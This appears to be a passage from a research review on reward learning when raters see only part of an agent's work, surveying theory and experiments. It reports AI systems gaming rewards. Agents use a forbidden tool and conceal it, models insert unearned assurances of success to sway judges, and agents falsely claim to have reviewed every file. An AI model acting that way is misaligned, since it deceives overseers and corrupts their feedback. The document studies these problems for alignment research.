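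In the paper's example, a rater judges two actions, worth −1 and 2, from a noisy signal that is right two-thirds of the time. The rater initially thinks both actions are equally likely, so their estimates after the two signals are 0 and 1. These estimates differ by a third of the true difference, so the developer can multiply by three to recover it. Noise alone therefore needn't create ambiguity.

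Lang and colleagues give a simpler limit on the error in a policy's average return for cases like this one, with as many observations as trajectories. Here it is 18ρ‖G‖. If the signal were right only 51% of the time, the developer would have to multiply by 50, and the limit would be 5,000ρ‖G‖. The return would still be identifiable, but a tiny mistake about the rater's beliefs could make the answer useless.

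Moderate errors can matter in the NumPy example too. Suppose the rater thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of being a quiet success, and so values the log at 0.5, but the developer assumes the rater's figure is 20%. The developer then infers that a quiet success is worth 2.5 instead of 5. Since a success with the long log is worth 4, training again favors the long log. The developer would have to assume less than 12.5% to get the right policy. If the rater instead thinks the chance is 90%, no wrong assumption by the developer changes the policy, because the inferred value of a quiet success is always at least 4.5.

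More comparisons don't correct a mistaken belief model. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, prove a related result for a learner that has to infer the true state. More comparisons shrink one part of their upper bound on the reward error, but not the part that comes from the learner's imperfect model of the environment.

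The beliefs in this result are the learner's, not the rater's, so the result doesn't transfer directly. It also requires that the effects of past events on the environment fade over time, which keeps errors from building up over a long trajectory. A coding project may not meet this condition, since changes such as deleting a test can persist.

### When the correction makes things worse

If the ambiguity remains, modelling the rater's beliefs can lead to worse behaviour than ignoring them. Lang and colleagues show this with three actions, two of which look the same to the rater. Suppose those two are worth 1 each, the third is worth 2, and the rater thinks the first two are equally likely when either occurs. The rater then correctly values both at 1, so ordinary training chooses the best action, the third.

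A learner that models the rater's beliefs can infer only that the values of the first two actions average 1. Values of 11 and −9 fit the feedback perfectly, and a learner that used them would choose the first action instead of the third. The theorem doesn't determine which of the fitting return functions a learner will find, so the outcome depends on how the developer chooses among them.

The paper suggests acting conservatively as one option for further research. Caution works well in this example because the third action is worth 2 under every return function that fits the feedback, while either of the others could be arbitrarily bad. It works less well when an agent either repairs or deletes a test and the report is the same in both cases. The rater valued that report at 6 by assuming 80% repairs and 20% deletions, so only that mixture has a certain value. If no other report is worth more,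 a learner that prepares for the worst possible values would deliberately delete the test a fifth of the time.

The developer could also collect different feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data leaves less ambiguity than either source alone, provided that each can resolve an ambiguity the other can't. If the rater saw the full record of one repair and valued it at 10, the developer could infer that a deletion is worth 30 − 40, or −10. A second rater with the same values but different beliefs would also help. Someone who thought repairs and deletions equally likely would value the report at 0 if a repair were worth 10 and a deletion −10, but at 7.5 if they were worth 5 and 10.

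Feedback from several environments can have a similar effect. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity about the reward. Its method for choosing informative environments and questions led to better decisions in new environments than uniform teaching with the same budget. For the coding agent, a useful second environment would be a project whose tests it can't delete. A truthful report of passing tests there would mean the agent had repaired the code, so the rater's choices would show how much they value a repair, provided they value repairs equally in both projects.

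## What would have to be known about the rater's beliefs?

To correct for a rater's limited view, a developer needs the belief matrix, which has a column for every trajectory the agent could have produced. The worked examples have only a handful of columns, but an agent that chooses between two options at each of 300 steps could produce 2^300 trajectories, or about 2 × 10^90. No developer could fill in a matrix that large, partly because raters don't have a probability in mind for each trajectory. Someone who reads "All tests pass" wonders whether the code works, not which of two sequences of 300 commands is more likely. Lang and Forré therefore replace trajectories with features, the properties of a piece of work that matter to the rater.

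### Beliefs about features

Suppose a rater cares about only two features: whether the agent finished the task, and whether its report falsely claims that it did. The ontology, λ, gives the true strength of each feature in each trajectory. If an agent gives up and then reports success, "finished" has a strength of 0 and "false claim" a strength of 1. The feature belief, ε, gives the strengths the rater infers from what they see. After a claim of success with test output attached, these might be 0.8 and 0.2. If R(f) is the value of feature f to the rater, then

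G(s) = Σ λ(s, f) · R(f) and G_obs(o) = Σ ε(o, f) · R(f)

where both sums run over the features. The rater applies the same values in both cases, and only the strengths differ.

This model also covers raters who see everything but misjudge it. A reviewer might read every line of a program and miss a security flaw, which then has a strength of 1 in the ontology and 0 in the feature belief. The earlier model is a special case in which every possible step is a feature, and a feature's strength is the number of times that step occurs. The main new assumption is that the values of features add up, so a false claim lowers the total by the same amount in a trivial task as in a critical one, unless the developer adds a feature for the difference.

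### When the feedback is enough

From ratings of only two kinds of report, a developer couldn't distinguish a rater who values a finished task at 1 and doesn't mind false claims (rater A) from one who values it at 2 and deducts 4 for a false claim (rater B). A third kind, which claims success without any evidence, would separate them if both raters thought such a claim was only 50% likely to be true.

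| Report | Belief in "finished" | Belief in "false claim" | Rater A's estimate | Rater B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claims success, with test output | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Claims success, without evidence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

A developer who knows the two belief columns now has two equations for two unknown values, and can solve them.

Lang and Forré call a model complete if any change in the values that leaves all the rater's estimates the same also leaves every true return the same, which removes the ambiguity. By their Theorem 2.11, a model is complete if the true features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of the rater's beliefs about the things they might see. The weights can be negative. This condition is also necessary if the developer knows nothing about the values in advance.

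In the example, the agent that gives up and claims success has true features of (0, 1). This equals 8/3 times the beliefs for the claim without evidence, minus 5/3 times those for the claim with test output. Applying the same weights to rater B's estimates gives

8/3 × (−1) − 5/3 × 0.8 = −4

which is the true return. The developer has worked out how much rater B minds a false claim, even though rater B was never certain of seeing one.

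The condition fails if raters never notice a harmful feature. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who judges four blocks of code for security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One block has a security flaw, but the person misses it. Because they never believe a flaw is present, their ratings carry no information about the value of flaws, and a return function that rewards flaws fits the ratings just as well as the true one. Adding a fifth block with a flaw that they do notice makes the model complete, even though they still miss the first flaw.

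For a coding agent, this means raters have to see some reports that lead them to conclude the agent deleted a test. If training makes such admissions rarer, it also removes the evidence needed for the correction. Knowing something about the raters' values in advance can partly make up for missing reports. If the developer already knew that rater B considers a false claim twice as bad as finishing the task is good, the claim with test output would be enough to find rater B's values.

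### Using a different set of features

Developers don't have a list of the features their raters use. Lang and Forré show that developers can use a different list if its model covers the rater's model. The developers' model covers the rater's if, for any values in the rater's model, some values in the developers' model produce the same true returns and the same estimates.

For example, a rater might think only about how many tests an agent ran, while the developer's model counts unit tests and integration tests separately. The developer's model covers the rater's model because it can give both kinds of test the same value. A model whose only feature is whether the agent finished can't cover a rater who objects to false claims.

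By Theorem 3.2, if the covering model is complete, any values in it that reproduce the rater's estimates also give the true returns. At least one set of values gives both, because the covering model covers the rater's model. Completeness means that any other set that gives the same estimates also gives the same returns. The developer therefore doesn't need to know which features the rater uses.

However, a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the one it covers. If raters always assume that an agent ran equal numbers of unit and integration tests, their feedback reveals only the sum of the values of the two test types. Requiring these values to be equal removes the ambiguity. Lang and Forré use the same method in a small example where a hand presses a button and the rater treats mirror-image scenes as equivalent. The ambiguity disappears if the developer's model requires equal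 rewards for such scenes, but not if it allows them to differ.

### Taking the features from a foundation model

Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, to supply the features. The network represents any text as a long list of internal numbers. Its numbers for the full trajectory would serve as the ontology, and those for what the rater saw would serve as the feature belief. The developer would fit weights so that a weighted sum of the feature-belief numbers predicts the rater's scores, then apply the same weights to the numbers for full trajectories. If raters give lower scores to reports that mention deleting a test, the weights should also lower the score of a trajectory that contains a deletion, even if the report omits it.

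This model covers the rater's model if a single linear formula translates the network's numbers into the rater's features, for both the true strengths and the beliefs. The formula has to exist, but the developer doesn't need to find it. Lang and Forré cite research on sparse autoencoders, which use linear maps to extract interpretable concepts from a network's internal numbers. This makes a formula for the true strengths plausible if the network is capable enough to recognise everything the rater cares about.

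Matching the beliefs is harder, because the network must misread a report in the same way as the rater. Lang and Forré call this the "most speculative part" of their proposal, and suggest three approaches:

- If the rater lacks information but not skill, the developer can use the same network for both and show it only the report when fitting the weights. This is close to ordinary training from human feedback, except that the reward model doesn't see the full trajectory until after it has learned from the ratings.
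- The developer can prompt or fine-tune the network to think like a typical rater. But a network can imitate a person's answers while its internal numbers still reflect what it knows.
- The developer can use an earlier, less capable version of the network, in the hope that it has the same blind spots as the rater.

Even the first approach could fail for final reports. Results for LLM judges and physicians on medical notes suggest that a network may treat an omission as stronger or weaker evidence of a problem than a person would.

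Lang and Forré haven't tested any of this experimentally. Their theory requires the belief model to cover the rater's exactly, and they leave an approximate version to future work. They also assume raters can state their estimates directly. Comparisons reveal estimates only up to a constant, and if the belief model uses a network's internal numbers, that constant can cause different errors for different trajectories. The weights would also have to carry over from short reports to very long trajectories. Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated raters whose beliefs are known.

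### Why ratings can't reveal both beliefs and values

Without further assumptions, a developer cannot learn a rater's beliefs and values together from the ratings instead of modelling the beliefs separately. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour because some planner always connects them, such as one that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless.

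Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Reversing both a sensible reward and its planner gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the person has the opposite goals and always acts against them. Observing the person in more situations doesn't necessarily rule out these explanations.

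The same problem arises with ratings of reports. Suppose a rater scores a claim of success 0.8 above an admission of failure, and cares only about whether the task is finished. They might value a finished task at 1 and think the claim is 80% likely to be true, or value it at 8 and think the claim is 10% likely to be true. They might even want the task left undone, valuing a finished task at −1, if they think that claims of success are always false and that 80% of admissions of failure are false.

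Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that developers need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, which observation alone can't supply. For report ratings, a fairly mild assumption might help a lot. A developer could ask raters what they think the agent did, separately from asking for a score, and assume they answer sincerely. This would measure the raters' feature beliefs directly, but only for the features the developer asks about. Asking could also change those beliefs, since a rater who had never thought about deleted tests might start to suspect that the agent deleted some.

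### The effect of a slightly wrong model

Any practical model of a rater will contain errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how much such errors matter when a learner infers a person's reward function from their actions. It measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite.

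Some errors are harmless. A wrong value for β, the consistency of the person's choices, only rescales the inferred reward. But an arbitrarily small error in the discount on later rewards can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the two reward functions are nearly unrelated. The reason is potential shaping, whose Φ terms cancel from step to step only if the discount is correct. If the learner uses γ₁ and the correct discount is γ₂, each step is left with an extra reward of

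(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

Φ can be any size, so this remainder can outweigh the true reward no matter how close the two discounts are. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small mistakes about how actions change the environment.

These are worst cases, and they concern rewards inferred from actions. When raters judge whole trajectories, a developer can recover the returns without knowing the discount. If there is no ambiguity, Lang and colleagues' limit on the error in the inferred return also applies. A small error can still change the best policy. Suppose the developer assumes rater A thinks a claim without evidence is 40% likely to be true, when rater A actually thinks it is 50% likely. Solving the two equations then gives a value of 0.95 for finishing the task and a bonus of 0.2 for a false claim. An agent trained on these values would lie whenever it failed, although rater A has no preference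 between a false claim and an honest admission.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, discuss more encouraging results from Chan and colleagues (2021). Wrong models of human behaviour also caused large errors in the inferred rewards in those experiments, but better models reduced the errors. Skalse and Abate leave environments with partial observability to future work.

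### When the learner is the one missing information

Some recent theory on partial observability, including the June 2026 paper by Zolnouri and Cayci, concerns information hidden from the learner, not from the rater. Zolnouri and Cayci assume that comparisons follow the sigmoid rule, based on the correct probabilities given the same history the learner sees. A rater who draws the wrong conclusion from a report doesn't fit this assumption.

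The part of their error bound that more comparisons can't reduce depends on the learner's average belief error, ε_b. For small errors, this part is proportional to √ε_b, so cutting ε_b to a quarter only halves it.

Their requirement that the effects of past events fade takes the form

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P is the smallest overlap between the outcomes of the same action in two different states, and κ_Φ is the smallest overlap between what the learner observes in two different states. Both range from 0 to 1. If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P must be above 0.6 for the condition to hold. For a coding agent whose state includes a record of every step, two different histories never lead to the same state, so κ_P is 0 and the condition can't hold.

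*RLAF* (2025) also deals with a learner that lacks information. It replaces the human rater with an automaton, a formal set of rules that ranks trajectories, and describes a reward function based on the learner's beliefs about what it can't see.

Zolnouri and Cayci contrast their work with that of Kausik and colleagues (2024), in which the learner sees the environment but the feedback depends on a hidden internal state. The setting in Kausik and colleagues is closer to the problem with final reports, where a developer can have the full trajectory and still not know what the rater believed after reading the last message.

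## Does training against a limited view produce misleading agents?

Theorem 4.5 predicts that training against a limited view will usually produce deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Lang and colleagues checked this only with simulated raters and a few possible trajectories. Other researchers have trained robots and language models against limited views, and their results support part of the prediction. Models learn to take forbidden shortcuts that the reward doesn't register, and some learn to write text that overstates its own quality. But none of these experiments trained an agent on long tasks using ratings of its final report alone. In one case, training also made a model more honest.

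### A robot hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case, in which simulated robots were trained on a person's choices between pairs of video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the evaluator to be holding the object.

The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the evaluator to judge. They kept the training method the same. This is a single anecdote with no measure of how often the trick appeared, but it involved a real human rater and required no intent on the robot's part. The robot couldn't describe its own work, so the case shows how a rater can be misled by a hidden fact rather than a false report.

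### Human evaluators with a time limit

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ordinary training teaches language models to mislead people when nobody intends it to. The paper contrasts this with experiments that deliberately induce misbehaviour. For example, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on intentionally flawed rewards that guided it towards known faults such as flattery.

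Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a Python program. They trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with a reward model that imitated people's evaluations of such arguments and the other with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models' replies.

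For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

People then evaluated outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelance readers had three minutes per question and access to the passage, which would take about 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. They all judged the output before anyone had used it, whereas *RLHS* (2025) studies feedback given after simulated consequences.

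| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three settings, but the models' accuracy barely improved. With the task-specific reward model, the readers ended up doing worse than chance.

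The evaluators didn't become careless. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Training had instead changed the outputs. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but readers found the trained model's inventions more convincing. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which made the error easy to spot.

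Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the student's tests. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so the students relied more on tests and less on reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program looked better to the students even though it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

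As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests that the weak reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

The arguments in the question-answering task resemble final reports, because a model writes them to support its own work and a reader has little time to check them. The programming task is different because the students could run the finished program. Neither task involved a long series of actions. The models trained on substitutes for human ratings, and the human evaluators only measured the effect.

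### What the reward model in that study could see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the training was ordinary. They examined the code and found that both reward models for the question-answering task were given only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the passage. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage.

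The model in training rarely saw enough of the passage either, because the code cut it off after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to identify the correct answer. A model that can't find the answer can raise its score only by arguing better. When they ran the original code themselves, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

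They then gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, had the model reason before answering, and repeated the training with the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that the original effect was fragile and probably inflated. They define reward hacking as requiring a fall in true performance, but deceptive inflation can happen without one, because a rater can come to overrate work that is no worse than before. Accuracy near chance also has little room to fall. So in the run with shortened passages, where reward rose and accuracy stayed flat, the arguments may still have become more misleading. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations that might have shown this.

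They also reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read, but they didn't test a corrected version.

Wen and colleagues replied that the passage was missing by design, since human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help, and that the published paper doesn't mention the restriction. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

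Their criticism weakens the claim that standard training produces this effect. But the flaw also makes the experiment relevant to agents rated on their final reports, because a reward model that reads an argument without the passage is much like a rater who reads a report without the trajectory. Under that restriction, the original training produced arguments that misled people more often. The rerun suggests that showing both models the evidence can make accuracy the easier way to earn a higher score.

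### A forbidden tool that the reward ignores

The clearest experiment on hidden actions comes from Li and colleagues. They trained three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in three environments.

In SearchQA, the agent answers factual questions by searching the web. It also has a tool called Insider Lookup, which returns the correct answer. The tool's documentation reserves it for analysts and internal review staff and forbids its use in the public search workspace. With each answer, the agent must write a source statement citing one to three documents. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, not on the tool use or the source statement.

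WebShop is a simulated online shop with about 1.18 million products. Li and colleagues added two forbidden tools, one that recommends the best match among the search results and one that searches the shop's internal database. The reward depends on whether the agent buys a suitable product at an acceptable price.

In the role-play environment, the agent receives a private work log that describes something wrong it supposedly did, such as leaving a backdoor in a client's code. The client then asks what happened, and the agent can confess or cover it up. A separate language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, measured deception in the answers and agreed with human annotators on 93.3% of 480 samples.

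The table shows each model before and after training for task reward alone.

| Measure | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA: used the forbidden tool | 0.2% → 99.7% | 0.9% → 99.9% | 0.1% → 100.0% |
| SearchQA: used it and concealed this | 0.1% → 14.6% | 0.1% → 7.4% | 0.0% → 5.2% |
| SearchQA: correct without it | 15.8% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% | 33.2% → 0.0% |
| WebShop: forbidden calls per episode | 5.17 → 1.02 | 1.52 → 1.05 | 1.38 → 1.16 |
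| Role-play: deception | 88.3% → 93.4% | 80.9% → 76.7% | 69.0% → 30.9% |
| Role-play: confession | 0.4% → 0.0% | 7.8% → 4.0% | 30.9% → 87.2% |

In SearchQA, all three models almost never used the forbidden tool before training and almost always used it afterwards. As with GLM-5, training favoured attempts that scored above the average for the same task, and an attempt that used the tool would nearly always score above that average if some of the others failed. With 120 questions per batch and five attempts at each, even a starting rate of 0.9% gives about five attempts that use the tool per batch. Even with general training for helpfulness and safety mixed in, the models still used the tool at least 99.8% of the time.

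However, the experiment makes the shortcut unusually attractive. The tool is always available, comes with a description of what it does, and supplies the exact answer that earns the reward. A coding agent that can delete a failing test has a comparable shortcut, but many tasks have none this direct.

### Use of the tool and concealment of it

The concealment figures need to be interpreted differently, because the reward ignored the source statement. An agent's reward was the same whether it hid or admitted using the tool, and most agents admitted it. In one published example, the agent's source statement credits the insider lookup for the answer.

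The figures also do not show that training made agents more likely to conceal the tool when they used it. Before training, Gemma used the tool in about 0.2% of episodes and concealed it in about 0.1%, or very roughly half of its uses. After training, it concealed about 15% of its uses. Qwen3-4B concealed roughly 11% of its uses before training and 7% after. The pre-training figures are too small and too heavily rounded for a precise comparison, but concealment rose no more than one would expect from the rise in use.

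Some concealed uses are also less serious than they sound. In another published example, an agent had to say whether two universities were in the same country. Its ordinary searches showed that one was in Turkey and the other in the United States. It then used the forbidden tool, received the answer "No", and cited only the search results. The cited pages supported the answer, but the agent's statement left out its use of the forbidden tool.

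SearchQA is therefore strong evidence that training on outcomes rewards hidden actions, but weak evidence about false reports. A test of false reports would need a reward that depends on the source statement, for example from a judge who gives a lower score when the agent admits to using a forbidden tool.

### Where the text and the table disagree

Li and colleagues write that training for task success drives deception to nearly 100% in all tasks. Their table supports this only for SearchQA.

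In WebShop, the average number of forbidden calls per episode fell for every model with training. The untrained models averaged more than one, and none of them completed a purchase successfully without a forbidden tool. An average close to one after training could mean that nearly every trained agent used a forbidden tool once, but the averages can't show that training made the violation more widespread.

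In role-play, deception rose for Gemma, fell slightly for Qwen3-4B and fell by more than half for Qwen3-8B. The largest model's confession rate rose from 31% to 87%, and its rate of false statements fell from 58% to 4%. It still made a harmful motive sound innocent in 62% of its answers.

The role-play reward also came from an unrestricted view, since the reward model received the private work log, the agent's reasoning and its answer. Li and colleagues argue that its view was still limited in effect, because a model of limited ability may not recognise a subtle omission even with all the text in front of it. That may explain why deception persisted in the two smaller models. But a rater who can see the wrongdoing and prefers a confession might also produce the Qwen3-8B result, so we can learn little from it about raters who read only the answer.

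### Adding a monitor that reads the trajectory

In a further condition, Li and colleagues added a monitor, a second language model that reads the whole trajectory and either describes a deceptive act, quoting evidence, or reports that it found none. A fixed verifier checks the accusation and gives it a score V. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty. Training gives the monitor a higher reward for accusations that the verifier accepts and penalizes it for false ones, so it keeps learning as the agent changes.

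If the verifier makes no mistakes, honesty is the agent's best choice as long as every deceptive policy π satisfies

λ · E[V] > [J_obs(π) − J(π)] − [J_obs(π*) − J(π*)]

where E[V] is the average score of the best accusation against π, and π* is an honest policy with the highest true return. The expected penalty must exceed what the agent gains from the rater's misjudgment.

In the earlier test-repair example, switching from "repair or leave" to "repair or delete" moved the rater's error by 3 in the agent's favour. The second policy deletes the test in half of its runs, so the condition requires a penalty of more than 6 per deletion. In this example, any penalty above 3 would be enough, because deleting tests also lowers the true return and the rater therefore scores the second policy only 1.5 higher. If the monitor caught only half of the deletions, the penalty for each one caught would have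 to double.

Training with the monitor reduced use of the forbidden tool to 0.0% in all three SearchQA models that had learned to use it. These models answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the tool, more than the untrained models had. In role-play, deception fell to between 6% and 9%. Monitors that stayed fixed lost their effect as training went on.

The comparison with ordinary training supports the view that the agents cheated because the reward didn't depend on what they did. It doesn't isolate the effect of seeing more, since the monitor also added an explicit penalty for deception. The SearchQA violation was also easy to recognise, because the tool's name appears in the trajectory and the monitor had the documentation that forbids using it.

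### When limited feedback only prevents improvement

A limited view can also make feedback useless without making anyone overrate the work. Wang and Wang (2026), in *The Observability Gap*, had a coding agent write programs that build a 3D scene with a house, trees and cars. A person saw only the rendered image and commented on what was wrong. To succeed, a scene needed all its objects at plausible sizes, standing on the ground and not overlapping.

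The agent failed in all ten runs under each of three sets of instructions, from vague to detailed. In one sequence, its program counted the ground as an obstacle, so every position for a tree or car seemed blocked and the program ran out of time. The person saw only that objects were missing and said so. The agent's next version placed the trees and cars but ignored the house when checking for collisions, so objects overlapped. When the person pointed out the overlap, the agent went back to checking for collisions with everything, including the ground, and the original failure returned.

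The person's comments were accurate each time, but the same visible fault could have several causes in the code. When Wang and Wang added one instruction to leave the ground out of collision checks, the agent succeeded within three cycles in each of three tests.

The study didn't train any model weights. The agent changed its code in response to comments and kept the functions that passed review, so the study doesn't test whether training rewards deception. The agent didn't hide its failures, and the evaluator didn't overrate them. It is a small case study, with one evaluator, one kind of task and one family of models, but it shows that correct ratings of a result may not contain enough information to improve the work behind it.

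### Models that learn to vouch for their own work

Other experiments are closer to the case of final reports, because the model being trained writes the text that is rewarded. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates agents' environments by predicting what a computer, website or tool would return in response to an agent's command. An LLM judge scored the predictions from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria, including format, factuality and consistency.

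During training, the simulator learned to add assurances such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. These additions raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. The team responded by mixing the judge's scores with scores from executable checks, at a ratio of nine to one, and by telling the judge to require an exact match wherever the output is predictable. They also showed the judge only the predicted output, not the simulator's reasoning, which could contain more self-praise.

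Although the simulator was imitating an environment rather than reporting on its own task, Yang and colleagues cite the case because an assurance of success that a judge rewards without proof is very close to the false claim in a coding agent's report. They also mention an earlier assistant, SALMON, which learned to end its answers by calling them helpful or perfect until its developers added a rule against judging its own performance. But one GPT-4 judge was harder to sway. In tests that Yang and colleagues cite, a fixed persuasive response with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons.

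In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubric scores increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation the user had requested was missing. To measure how much these claims could raise the score, the researchers flagged responses containing them and had a language model judge regrade those responses, with instructions not to give credit for the claims alone. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new instructions also required the judge to quote evidence for each criterion, so some of the fall may reflect stricter grading in general.

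Whether training produces such claims depends heavily on the reward model. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compares models trained with different rewards on the same 541 tasks, which test whether a response follows precise instructions. Before training, the model ended 10 responses with a summary or self-assessment, and one response explicitly claimed to meet the requirements. After training with a reward model called Rubric-ARM, it ended 133 responses this way, and 56 of them claimed compliance. After training with another reward model, Rubric-RM, it ended 17 responses this way, and one of them claimed compliance.

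The Rubric-ARM model's claims about its own work were often false. It broke 63% of the instructions about capital letters, partly because it added text around its answers. The Rubric-RM model broke 34% of them but rarely vouched for its own work. A reward model can therefore allow poor work without encouraging false claims about it.

Chance also affects whether training produces misleading agents. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model solved school mathematics problems and was rewarded when a judge approved its solutions. The judge was based on the same model and didn't have the correct answers. In three of five training runs, each from a different random starting point, the judge's approval rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 24%. In the other two, approval fell slightly.

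In two of the runs where approval rose, the researchers also showed the solutions to a judge from a different model family. That judge approved 35% of incorrect solutions before training and 62% and 64% after the two runs, so the model hadn't merely exploited a quirk of its own judge. The researchers then tried a reward based on a verifier that solved each problem itself before seeing the model's answer. With that reward, the approval rate almost exactly matched the share of correct answers throughout training, but the model still didn't get better at mathematics.

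## How often do agents' reports misstate the work?

Training experiments show how misleading reports can arise, but not how common they are among the agents people use. Several studies from 2026 compare these agents' reports with records of what the agents did. The headline figures range from about 2% of coding sessions to 80% of incomplete file reviews, largely because the studies count different things.

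### Claims to have reviewed every file

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, five tasks in which an agent reviews a collection of files. Depending on the task, the agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, checks mathematical proofs before sign-off, audits the security of a billing service, reviews cloud infrastructure settings, or decides whether a payments service is ready for release. The prompts ask the agent to say how it scoped its review, but don't pressure it to lie. Every collection fits in each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so every agent could have read all the files.

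An agent "touches" a file when its tools return at least one line that appears in no other file in the collection. Opening the file counts, and so does a search that prints such a line, but seeing only the filename doesn't. Files touched by subagents, which the main agent launches to share the work, also count. The rule is lenient, because one line of a long file is enough. The researchers apply it directly to the tool output in the trajectory, without using a model to judge.

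An LLM judge then compares the list of untouched files with the agent's final message and any report the agent saved. If the agent left a file untouched, the judge checks whether the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, didn't mention the gap, or admitted it. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it makes the false claim or doesn't mention the gap.

Twelve models each ran every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. Of the 1,140 runs, 774 (67.9%) left at least one file untouched. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those 774.

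| Model | Runs with untouched files | Of these: false claim of full review | Gap not mentioned | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
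| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| All models | 67.9% | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or made a false claim about it, while Grok-4.6 made few false claims but usually did not mention the gap. Counting only false statements would make Grok-4.6 look far more honest than Claude Fable 5, although both misled the reader in about 76% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models were less misleading within the Claude and GPT families.

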